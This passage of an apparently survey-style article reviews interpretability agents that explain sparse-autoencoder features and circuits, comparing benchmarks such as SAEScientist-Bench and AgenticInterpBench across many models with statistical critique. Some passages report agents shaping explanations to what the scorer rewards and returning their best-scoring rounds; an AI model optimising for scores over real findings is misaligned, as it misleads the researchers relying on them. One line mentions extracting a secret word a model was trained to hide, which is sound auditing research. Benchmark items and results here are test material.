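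The scoring method therefore explains the human results better than feature quality does, though feature quality probably still limits scores on the most diffuse features. Using a small model may have lowered scores, because a stronger scorer might handle a detailed explanation, and a stronger agent might remember its findings and drop bad hypotheses sooner. Parkhamchuk and Payne did not try a second model in either role, so we can't tell from their results how much a stronger model would help in each.

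A stronger agent might also improve only at scoring well. The existing agent rarely used steering, which would have shown a feature's effects on the output, because steering results did not raise its detection or fuzzing scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's.

### Tests with more room to improve

A similar agent did much better on a different test. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 both to run the agent and to write the one-shot explanations it was compared with, drawing on the same source of activating texts for both. The test covered 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three target models.

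In one of their examples, the one-shot explanation was that a feature responds to English negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", saw no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't".

Han and colleagues measured predictive accuracy much as Bills and colleagues did, by correlating simulated activations with real ones. Averaged over all layers, it rose from 0.64 for one-shot explanations to 0.71 for the agent's. They also measured generative accuracy by having a language model write new sentences from the explanation alone and calculating the share that activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest known example. Generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59.

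At layer 23 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer closest to the one that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied, predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, while generative accuracy doubled from 0.28 to 0.56. These figures are rough because they come from only ten features, but a team that measured only prediction at this layer would have concluded that the experiments added almost nothing. However, the generative test favours the agent, because the agent spends its run writing texts and keeping explanations whose texts activate the feature, while the one-shot explainer gets no such practice.

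Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested something that detection and fuzzing ignore, namely what a feature makes the target model more likely to write. Their agent, driven by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes one description of the texts that activate a feature and another of the tokens the feature promotes when amplified. If Δ(v) is the change in the model's raw score for token v, the score for the second description is

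S = (Σ Δ(v) over promoted tokens it covers − Σ |Δ(v)| over suppressed tokens it covers) / Σ Δ(v) over all promoted tokens.

The score includes this subtraction because an earlier version counted only promoted tokens, so a vague description that covered everything could score well.

Across 250 features, revision raised the average score for descriptions of the input from 83.3% to 93.3%, and for descriptions of the output from 32.5% to 69.5%. The two scores are different measures, but the input score had less room to rise. The output descriptions also contain information that an input description would miss. For instance, one feature responds to text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.

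Some of this improvement comes from optimising the test itself, since the agent sees its scores as it works and returns its best-scoring round. But the scores also depend on effort. The team also ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, a general-purpose coding harness, on 25 features. It met all the criteria on 2 of them with a limited budget and on 19 with no budget limit, using about four times as many tokens. Every investigator in the study used the same underlying model, so the results don't show how a weaker or stronger one would do.

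Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) challenge the idea of a ceiling set by the features more directly in *Multi-shot AutoInterp*. They argue that features which look uninterpretable may only be unsuited to one-shot explanation. One feature had seemed opaque to the researchers, but one of their agents explained it as responding to tokens that represent conceptual parallelism.

Their main result is "7.7% greater prediction accuracy" than current automated methods on SAE features that are difficult to interpret. This measures how accurately the explanations predict activations, not how many features the agents explained, and the gain on ordinary features could be smaller. The increase could also be relative or absolute, which would raise an accuracy of, say, 60% to 64.6% or 67.7% respectively. The abstract doesn't name the underlying model or report a comparison between models, so the result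 is evidence that running experiments helps, but it doesn't show whether using a stronger model to run them would help.

### Comparing underlying models

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando did compare underlying models. Their agent has two loops. One finds features worth explaining, by grouping prompts with similar activations and testing which features are unusually active in each group. The other revises explanations, as it did for the French feature described earlier.

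Each model wrote a one-shot explanation of a feature and then up to four revisions. The team ranked the explanations by seven metrics and counted how often a revision came first.

| Underlying model | Features | One-shot ranked first | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

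Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that more capable models revise better and that agents like theirs will improve along with language models. The trend is consistent with this, but the test compares four revisions with only one one-shot explanation, which makes a revision more likely to rank first by chance. If all five explanations were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time, or about half the time if the four revisions were near-copies that always scored alike. Real revisions fall somewhere in between, so chance alone could produce a rate anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

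Gemini's 79.2% falls within that range. Claude's 83.3% is just above it, since a revision won on 50 of 60 features and the top of the range corresponds to an expected 48. Neither result shows that revising improved the explanations.

There is better evidence that GPT-4o mini revises badly. At layer 17, its first revision ranked first on only 6% of features, compared with 24.5% for Gemini's first revision and 34% for GPT-4o mini's own one-shot explanation. Revising may therefore help only above some minimum level of capability. But these percentages compare each model's revisions with its own first attempt, so they don't show which model's final explanations were best. If a model's first attempts were excellent, its revisions could rarely rank first.

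The gains for neurons that Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuronScope* may also come partly from extra attempts. GPT-4o revised each explanation for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round and keeping the one that scored highest. This raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, and the gains had become small by the fifth round. Since revision produced up to 40 new candidates for each original explanation, the best of 40 one-shot explanations would have been a fairer baseline. The researchers tried no other model for the revisions, so the levelling-off could reflect the limits of GPT-4o, of the scorer or of the neurons.

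Comparing several underlying models on Parkhamchuk and Payne's test could easily mislead, even with everything else held fixed. Suppose a stronger model investigated feature 1, found what the expert found about "thus far" and "to date", and wrote the expert's explanation. Its detection score would be 59%, while a weaker model that found only "so far" would score 97.5%. A model that learned to write explanations like Delphi's would avoid the low score, but its score wouldn't reflect anything else it had discovered. If scores stayed flat as models got stronger, that could mean that stronger models investigate no better, or that they investigate much better but the test doesn't measure the improvement.

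## Ten agents searching a sparse autoencoder for concepts

When an agent explains a feature in words, its score depends partly on whether another model understands the explanation. SAEScientist-Bench (Tan et al., September 2026) avoids this problem by reversing the task. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and has to find the SAE feature that best represents it. It submits only the feature's number, so its wording can't affect the score. The benchmark also compares ten underlying models on the same tasks, far more than the studies described so far.

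### The search

The target model is Gemma-2-9B-IT, a version of Gemma 2 trained for chat. Tan and colleagues use two SAEs, at layers 9 and 20, each with 131,072 features. Six of the 20 tasks concern languages. The others cover topics such as cats, gardening advice, job postings, weather forecasts and reports of clinical symptoms.

The agent has a single white-box tool, and each request can include up to 64 texts the agent has written. The tool either lists the most active features on each text or measures features the agent specifies. For each feature, it returns the activation and the feature's rank among all 131,072 features. The agent has up to 60 minutes per task and no internet access, and it can't steer the target to see what a candidate feature does. Each agent investigated every task three times, for a total of 600 investigations. An investigation used about eight requests and 82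 texts on average.

For each task, Tan and colleagues fixed a reference feature in advance. For cats, they took the feature that Neuronpedia offers for steering. For concepts without such a preset, they retrieved candidates using 12 texts, half of which expressed the concept, and checked them on 20 more. They later scored the agents on those same 20 texts, which the agents never saw. The reference features had an advantage because Tan and colleagues picked them partly for doing well on those texts.

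### Three scores for one feature

Eight of the 20 texts express the concept, and the other 12 are controls, most of them deliberately easy to mistake for it. For Portuguese, the controls include a sentence in Spanish and an English sentence about Portuguese grammar. A feature's activation on a text is the average of its three highest activations on single tokens, so that one odd word doesn't decide the result.

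The Rank score measures how prominent the feature is when the concept is present:

Rank = 100 × 2r_ref / (r_f + r_ref).

Here r_f is the submitted feature's average activation rank in the dictionary over the eight positive texts, where rank 1 is the most active feature, and r_ref is the same average for the reference feature. A feature with the same average rank as the reference scores 100, and the maximum score is 200.

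The Activation score measures how well the feature separates the positive texts from the controls:

Activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1).

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation scores 100 and guessing scores 0.

The Steering score measures whether the feature changes what the target writes. Gemma answers 20 ordinary instructions, such as explaining gravity to a ten-year-old. It answers each one normally, then while steered with the feature, and then while steered with a random direction of the same length. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept, without knowing which answer is which. If T_f, T_base and T_random are the average ratings, then

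Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4).

The Overall score is the plain average of the three.

These scores can differ widely for the same feature, as one of the Portuguese investigations shows. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature whose average position was 643rd, while the reference feature's was 13th. Its Rank score was therefore 100 × 26 / 656, or about 4, even though 643rd out of 131,072 is in the top 0.5%. The submitted feature separated the texts perfectly and scored 88.75 on Steering, slightly above the reference feature's 85. Its Overall score was 64.2, compared with 95 for the reference feature.

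Sol had also measured the reference feature, without knowing it was the reference, and had a good reason to prefer another. The reference feature activated at 33.67 on an English passage about the Portuguese language, but at only 20.96 on a passage written in Portuguese. The feature Sol chose didn't activate on the English passage. Claude Opus 4.8 ran a similar test and found that the reference feature activated more than four times as strongly on a French passage about Brazil as on a Portuguese one. The reference feature evidently responds to Portuguese-speaking countries and their culture as well as to the language, but none of the 12 controls activated it strongly enough to lower its score. An agent can lose points for a sound decision, so the reference scores shouldn't be read as the most a good investigator could achieve.

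### A good test and a wrong conclusion

Claude Opus 5, which finished second overall, made a much worse choice on the same Portuguese task. It wrote a passage about a morning trip to a bakery and translated it into Spanish and English. This was a good test because the three passages differed in almost nothing but language. The candidate feature scored 3.81 on the Portuguese passage, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. Opus 5 submitted it, although a feature for Portuguese should not be most active on English. The feature scored 0.08 on Rank, 41.7 on Activation and 0 on Steering. When the evaluators steered Gemma with it and asked for an introduction, Gemma introduced itself in English.

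Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used nearly the same design, with a passage about going to the market. Its candidate was the reference feature itself, so it matched the reference on every score, with 26.33 in Portuguese, 1.80 in Spanish and 0 in English.

Opus 5 could interpret such results correctly on other tasks. While looking for a cat feature, it found a candidate that was slightly more active than the reference feature on a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which activated the candidate at 44.00 and 24.54. Opus 5 concluded that the candidate detected the letters "cat", rejected it and submitted the reference feature.

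GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, made an error like the Portuguese one when it searched for a feature for clinical symptoms. It sensibly ruled out features that also responded to hospital administration or to a customer's complaint about a damaged product. Then it tested its favoured feature on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, just details such as the man's job and family, and the feature responded at 70.25. GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report and submitted the feature, which mostly tracks the format of clinical notes.

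These cases show that designing an experiment and drawing the right conclusion from it are separate abilities, and that even a model near the top of the table can fail at drawing the conclusion, which seems like the easier of the two. Because they are individual cases, they don't show which models misread results most often.

### How the ten agents ranked

The table gives the averages over 20 tasks and three runs. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

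| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 ± 1.87 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 ± 0.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 ± 2.20 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 ± 1.01 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 ± 5.42 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
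| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 ± 0.61 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 ± 0.86 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 ± 2.80 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 ± 2.62 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 ± 7.40 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

All ten agents separated positive texts from controls fairly well, and the best came close to the reference on that measure. On Steering, none scored much more than half of the reference's 57.75. Tan and colleagues describe this as a gap in the agents' ability to find features with causal effects. The low Steering scores also result from the tool, since the agents could not try a feature before choosing it for steering.

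Many of the differences between neighbours are too small to mean anything. If two agents have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over three runs each, the standard error of the gap between their averages is

√((s₁² + s₂²) / 3).

Kimi K3 leads Opus 5 by 0.41 points, with a standard error of 1.1. Of the nine gaps between agents next to each other in the ranking, only the 2.29-point gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol is more than twice its standard error. Those two agents ran in different harnesses, Gemini in Cursor, a commercial coding tool, and Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. The gap between the top and bottom agents is 15.6 points, about 3.5 times its standard error of 4.4.

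The ranking also depends on the choice of concepts. Kimi K3 scored highest of any agent (82.7) on the eight professional tasks, such as tax filing and job postings. But it scored lowest (53.1) on the four tasks about specialised reports, such as clinical symptoms and weather forecasts, where Opus 5 scored 71.5. If the benchmark gave each of its four categories equal weight, Opus 5 would lead and Kimi K3 would come second.

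The ranking also depends heavily on the Rank score, which accounts for 9.1 of the 15.6 points separating Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Averaging only Activation and Steering would move Sol from seventh place to fifth, 1.5 points behind Kimi K3. Someone who wants a feature to monitor or steer a model may not care whether that feature is the 13th or the 643rd most active, so for that purpose the top five would be nearly tied.

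### A correlation that rests on four models

Tan and colleagues also compared their scores with a measure of general ability, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the version they used, 4.2, includes coding, scientific reasoning, office work spread over long projects, and questions about lengthy professional documents. It contains no interpretability test.

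The reported rank correlation between the index and the Overall score is 0.80, but it is based on only four models, the ones with index scores at the high reasoning setting that the benchmark used.

| Model | Index | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
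| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| Correlation with index | | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A rank correlation looks only at the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's place on one list and its place on the other, then for n models without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

On the Overall score, the two rankings differ only in that Sol and Gemini swap places. Each is off by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

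Four models can be ranked in 24 orders. One order matches the index exactly, which gives a correlation of 1.00, and three swap a single pair of neighbours, which gives 0.80. So if the benchmark were unrelated to general ability and ranked the models at random, it would produce a correlation of at least 0.80 in 4 cases out of 24, or one in six. It would produce a correlation of 0.40 or more, as for Rank and Steering, in 9 cases out of 24.

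The perfect correlation for Activation is less likely to be luck, since it would arise by chance one time in 24. However, it depends on Grok 4.6 beating Sol by 0.08 points, when each agent's score varied by nearly a full point between runs. If Sol had scored slightly higher than Grok 4.6, the correlation would have been 0.80 here as well. Tan and colleagues also calculated four correlations, which makes it more likely that at least one would be high by chance.

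Adding other models from the benchmark weakens the pattern. On the next version of the index, 4.3, with every model at its maximum reasoning setting, Artificial Analysis scores Opus 5 at 51, Sol at 47 and Luna at 38. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists Kimi K3 at 44 and Sonnet 5 at 38 on the same version. Kimi K3 ranks below Sol on the index but scored 8.5 points higher on the benchmark. Across these five models, the rank correlation between the index and the Overall score is about 0.4. This check is rough because the agents ran at the high setting, not the maximum, and five models are hardly a better sample than four.

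General ability may still matter. The four models in the original comparison span only five points on the index, so differences in training or harness could easily mask the effect of general ability. A test of scaling needs a much wider range, which newer models could already provide. On a more recent version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* puts Gemini 3.8 Flash at 31 and its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 59.

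### Larger and newer models from the same company

Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. The three Claude models all ran in Cursor. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are from the same generation, but Sonnet is smaller and cheaper. Opus 5 leads by 13 points on version 4.3 of the general index but by only 0.37 on the benchmark, with a standard error of 1.3, so the larger model had no measurable advantage on this task.

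Opus 5 submitted the reference feature in 25 of its 60 investigations and Sonnet 5 in 24, but they tended to miss it for different reasons. In 21 investigations, Sonnet 5 saw the reference feature in its search results but passed over it without testing it directly. Opus 5 did this only five times, but in 27 other investigations it tested the reference feature and then chose something else. Opus 5 experimented more thoroughly, but either its tests or its interpretation of them did not lead to better choices by the benchmark's standard.

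Opus 4.8, from the previous generation, scored 2.84 points lower than Opus 5. The standard error of that gap is 3.1, mostly because Opus 4.8's scores varied so much between runs. These figures are consistent with either a real gain between generations or no gain.

OpenAI's models show a larger difference by size. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Luna as a smaller model in the same family as Sol, and both ran in Codex. Sol scored 7.0 points more than Luna, with a standard error of 4.3. Steering and Activation together account for 5.4 points of the difference, and Rank accounts for the rest. This suggests that the larger model does better, but Luna's results varied too much to be sure from three runs. Sol also beat the older GPT-5.5 by 2.9 points, but GPT-5.5 ran in Cursor, so the gain could come from the newer model, the different harness, or both.

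### Running an agent three times

Repeating an investigation made about as much difference as changing the model. Tan and colleagues looked back at each agent's three runs on every task and kept the one with the highest Steering score.

| Agent | Steering, average run | Steering, best of three | Gain | Tasks with the same feature in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 30.26 | 38.09 | 7.83 | 50% |
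| Claude Opus 5 | 28.99 | 37.00 | 8.01 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.66 | 42.94 | 13.28 | 35% |
| Grok 4.6 | 31.47 | 46.00 | 14.53 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.55 | 38.34 | 11.79 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.43 | 26.66 | 4.23 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.16 | 37.69 | 7.53 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.19 | 32.31 | 9.12 | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.28 | 38.16 | 13.88 | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.54 | 29.38 | 8.83 | 30% |

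The average scores range from 20.5 for Luna to 31.5 for Grok 4.6, a difference of 10.9 points. Keeping the best of three runs adds between 4.2 and 14.5 points, or 9.9 on average. Luna's best-of-three score is slightly higher than Opus 5's average score. All ten models date from about the same time, so the choice of model would probably matter more if the comparison included much older or much newer ones.

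Running an agent several times helps only when the runs produce different answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash submitted the same feature in all three runs on 55% of tasks and gained the least from repetition, while GLM-5.2 did so on only 20% and gained almost 14 points. An inconsistent agent has more to gain because its average run is further below its best.

Tan and colleagues could pick out the best run only because they had already steered Gemma with every submitted feature. A user who had three candidate features but no such scores, and picked one at random, would on average do no better than with a single candidate, despite three times the work.

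Taking the most popular answer doesn't solve the problem either. In one round of the Portuguese task, the ten agents submitted six different features. Three of those features made Gemma answer in Portuguese, but only one agent submitted each of them. Two other features were submitted by three agents each, and both scored zero on Steering, so a vote would have chosen a feature that didn't work.

A direct test would have worked much better. Gemma introduced itself in Portuguese when steered with the features that succeeded and in English when steered with those that failed, so asking it to introduce itself under each feature would have been enough to tell them apart. For this task, a tool that checks each candidate this way could turn much of the best-of-three gain into a real one, and it might also help an agent that runs only once.

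Such a tool would need to check whether the answers are coherent as well as whether the concept appears. When agents looked for a feature for real estate listings, Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected one candidate because it also responded to other advertisements, while Kimi K3 accepted it. Kimi K3's choice scored 94.4 on Steering, against 90.0 for the feature that Sol and Grok 4.6 preferred. But GPT-4o judged 52.5% of the answers produced with Kimi K3's choice to be broken or incoherent, compared with 32.5% for the alternative. The Steering score does not measure coherence, so choosing the best run by that score alone would favour the feature that produces more broken or incoherent answers.

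### More searching did not go with better results

The agents differed greatly in how much they searched. Kimi K3 came first with an average of five requests and 39 texts per investigation. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the most requests, about 21, and came sixth. Sol wrote the most texts, 115, and came seventh. Opus 5 tested 80 candidate features per investigation and Sonnet 5 tested 14, yet their scores were nearly equal. GLM-5.2 searched about as little as Kimi K3 but scored 13.6 points lower.

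Across the ten agents, the Overall score has a rank correlation of about −0.2 with the number of texts and 0.2 with the number of features tested. With so few agents, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Tan and colleagues conclude that success depends less on how much an agent searches than on whether it chooses informative counterexamples and reads the results accurately. The Portuguese and clinical cases support this, since Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 already had the measurements they needed to reject their candidates.

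However, these figures compare different agents, and SAEScientist-Bench let each one decide when to stop searching. An agent may search longer because it is struggling, which would hide any benefit of the extra work. To measure the effect of more searching, researchers would have to give the same model different search budgets on the same tasks.

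## Four models explaining circuits with known answers

SAEScientist-Bench compared its agents' choices with reference features, some of which were debatable. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by using target models whose inner workings they already knew. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 small transformers with a total of 163 labelled components. Their agent, HyVE (short for "hypothesize, validate, explain"), receives the list of components in a circuit and has to work out what each one does. They tested HyVE with four underlying models, and because it works in fixed stages, they could also check at which stage each model went wrong.

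### Building a transformer around a known program

The transformers come from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). Each one starts as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into the weights of a transformer, so we know exactly which component carries out each step. However, compiled transformers look very different from trained ones, and most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new transformer to copy the compiled one's internal steps as well as its answers.

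The training relies on activation patching. Let I(M, b, s, V) be the output of model M on input b when component V takes the activation it would have on another input s. C is the compiled transformer, N is the new one, and π(V) is the component of N that should do the job of V. For every component V in the circuit, training reduces the difference between

I(C, b, s, V) and I(N, b, s, π(V)).

Components of N outside the circuit could still influence the answer, in which case the program would describe only part of what N does. So for every component U outside the circuit, training also reduces the difference between I(N, b, s, U) and the correct answer for b, so patching U should not change the answer. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until the models passed both kinds of patching test on all the validation data. The weights of the new transformers are also distributed much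 more like those of an ordinary trained network.

AgenticInterpBench uses 84 of the 86 models in this collection. Khan and colleagues traced each component back to its step in the program, wrote a sentence describing its role and gave it one of five tags. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists how often each tag occurs.

| Tag | What the component does | Component type | Number |
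|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the content of each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Marks whether a token has some property | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention | 32 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

A model is much less likely to recognise these circuits and repeat a published explanation than it would be with famous ones. Most of the programs are obscure, and Gupta and colleagues assigned each attention head in the compiled transformer to a random head in the same layer of the new one. Khan and colleagues also left out the two models that perform indirect object identification, a task whose circuit in GPT-2 is well known. A model could still have seen the programs and labels, which have been public since 2024.

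Guessing is probably a bigger concern than recall. HyVE receives examples of the task's inputs and outputs, and the average circuit has only 1.94 components. An agent that works out the task from the examples can often guess what each component does without examining the network.

### One circuit from observation to explanation

One of the 84 circuits is the running-fraction circuit described earlier, in which an MLP layer marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks. Given the input c, x, a, it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3.

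Khan and colleagues followed HyVE's work on the MLP layer, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model. In the observation stage, HyVE may record activations but not change them. Claude wrote code to compare the layer's outputs for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other letters, which differed from each other by only 0.04 to 0.07. Claude hypothesised that the layer detects "x" and marks it in the same way at every position.

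The validation stage requires an intervention. Claude planned to replace the layer's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, and then do the reverse. If the hypothesis was right, the running fraction would change as though the letter had changed. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, close to the 1 expected from a complete switch, so Claude accepted the hypothesis.

When a test refutes a hypothesis or gives an ambiguous result, HyVE proposes another that takes account of what it has ruled out. It gets up to three hypotheses per component and up to five attempts to run code in each stage. If all three hypotheses fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. HyVE shows the underlying model the five tags only after investigating every component, so that the tags can't influence the hypotheses. Finally, the model writes a description of the whole task.

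The averaging head shows how a partly wrong explanation can get through this process. One description was right that the head computes the running fraction but wrong that it attends mainly to the x's. The head attends equally to all positions so far and averages their marks. The planned test was to replace the head's output with its average value and check whether the running fraction became less accurate. That would happen under either account, so the test could not distinguish between them, but inspecting the head's attention weights could have.

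### A large gap and a mixed order

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with three frontier models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and with Qwen-3-Coder-30B, an open model small enough to run on their own hardware. Tag accuracy is the share of components that received the right tag. Description quality gives full credit for a correct description of a component and half credit for a partly correct one. Task accuracy is the share of circuits whose overall task the agent described correctly. Code execution is the share of the agent's attempts to run code that succeeded.

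| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task accuracy | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code execution | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Qwen is far behind on descriptions and tasks. Its task accuracy is 0.38 below that of GPT-5.4, the weakest of the three frontier models, and with 84 tasks the standard error of such a gap is only about 0.07. This is good evidence that the underlying model matters when the differences are large. It doesn't show which difference matters, since Qwen is smaller than the others, comes from another company and specialises in code. Khan and colleagues also ran Qwen with more randomness (a temperature of 0.7, against 0 for the other models).

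The tag scores look much closer, but they are much easier to get. Mapper is the most common tag for MLP layers, and aggregator is the most common for attention heads. An agent that always gave those two answers would be right on 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without running any experiments. Qwen scored 67%, and even Claude's 79% is a modest improvement on that rule.

Among the frontier models, Claude has the highest tag accuracy, Gemini has the highest task accuracy, and the two are practically tied on descriptions. Gemini's lead of 0.08 over Claude on tasks is only slightly more than one standard error, but its lead of 0.20 over GPT-5.4 is about three standard errors. Khan and colleagues repeated 31 of the tasks three times with each model, and the order on tasks stayed the same, with averages of 0.86 for Gemini, 0.72 for Claude and 0.58 for GPT-5.4.

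The choice of judges is unlikely to explain the order of the four models. The judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, each scored their own task descriptions slightly higher than the other judge did, but both ranked the models in the same order on tasks.

However, task accuracy is a weak measure of how well an agent interprets a network. For the final description, HyVE instructs the model to trust the input-output examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. A model that is good at inferring rules from examples could describe the task correctly even if it got every component wrong. The description scores better reflect what the agents learned about the network, and on those scores Gemini has no real lead over Claude.

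The models also used different amounts of compute, although they had the same limits. Claude read 34.5 million tokens over the whole benchmark, while Gemini read 12.8 million. Claude cost $1.76 per circuit, GPT-5.4 cost $0.92, and Gemini cost $0.40.

### Where the investigations failed

For 17 components from ten of the tasks, Khan and colleagues also rated the steps that led to each explanation. They rated whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations and whether the planned test would really support or refute it, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

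| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis follows from observations (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Soundness of planned test (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code execution (0–1) | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The frontier models rarely went beyond their evidence when they formed a hypothesis. Each fully grounded 16 of its 17 hypotheses and partly grounded the other. Qwen fully grounded only seven. It often began with a valid but vague observation and then added details that the observation didn't support, such as a special role for one neuron. A stronger model would have almost no room to improve on this measure, although a grounded hypothesis can still be wrong.

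Among the frontier models, GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests of its hypotheses, but only 52% of its code ran. Claude's code ran 93% of the time, but its tests were less likely to settle the question. Gemini was between the two on both measures.

A test yields useful evidence only if the plan is sound and the code runs. As a rough measure of how often both happen, we can convert the soundness rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply it by the execution rate:

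| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness × execution | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

The two rows nearly match. That is partly luck, because the soundness ratings cover only 17 components, the raters agreed only moderately, and agents can retry code that fails. But the match fits Khan and colleagues' conclusion that validation is the bottleneck. It also suggests that GPT-5.4 did worst of the three frontier models because of its code, not its reasoning. If GPT-5.4 had Claude's execution rate, its product would be 0.80, the highest of the four.

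Khan and colleagues found that models which left fewer components unresolved tended to produce better explanations. Claude settled on a hypothesis most reliably, and GPT-5.4 did so least reliably of the frontier models. However, a hypothesis counts as resolved when the agent decides that its own test supports it, so a high resolution rate may partly reflect weak tests, which are easier to pass.

### What a better model or a better library would fix

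Many of the code failures look preventable with better tools. Agents confused array shapes, called the helper functions incorrectly, miscounted positions because of the special token at the start of each input, or forgot to store their output in a variable named "result", as HyVE requires. Every attempt also starts in a fresh process, so an agent must rebuild everything after even a trivial mistake. Goodfire's live notebook avoids this by keeping the session in memory.

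General coding ability does not explain which models made these mistakes. MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026) reproduces scores from Artificial Analysis, where GPT-5.4 has 57.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 46.4. Their execution rates in HyVE are in the reverse order. With three models, that would happen by chance one time in six, so it doesn't show that models that are better at coding do worse. GPT-5.4 may have failed more often because its more thorough tests needed more complicated code. But a higher coding score evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can handle an unfamiliar library.

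A library with a ready-made function for each common experiment would leave the agent less code to write. *Circuit Oracle* describes an agent that works this way. It receives written instructions and suitable tools for each kind of task. It also reads an attribution graph, which maps how a model's internal features influence one another and the output. Without fine-tuning, the agent matched or beat specialised methods on three tasks, including getting models to reveal a word they had been trained to keep secret. Those methods did not use the attribution graph, so the graph may have contributed more to these results than the ready-made tools did.

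Better functions would help less when an agent plans the wrong experiment. If it removes the averaging head when it should examine where the head attends, the result will be uninformative even if the code works. Stronger models may help more here, since Qwen planned by far the weakest tests, but among the frontier models test quality does not simply follow model strength. A scaffold could also prompt the agent to name a rival explanation and say how the test would rule it out.

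Some of the discipline already comes from the scaffold, because HyVE's instructions require an intervention. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent was free to choose its experiments and rarely used steering. An agent that can run a causal test may therefore not do so unless the scaffold requires it, and a benchmark that gives agents complete freedom will measure whether they choose to run such tests as well as their ability. Later cases show how much the choice of scaffold and tools can matter when agents audit a model's behaviour.

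### A circuit in a real model reverses the order

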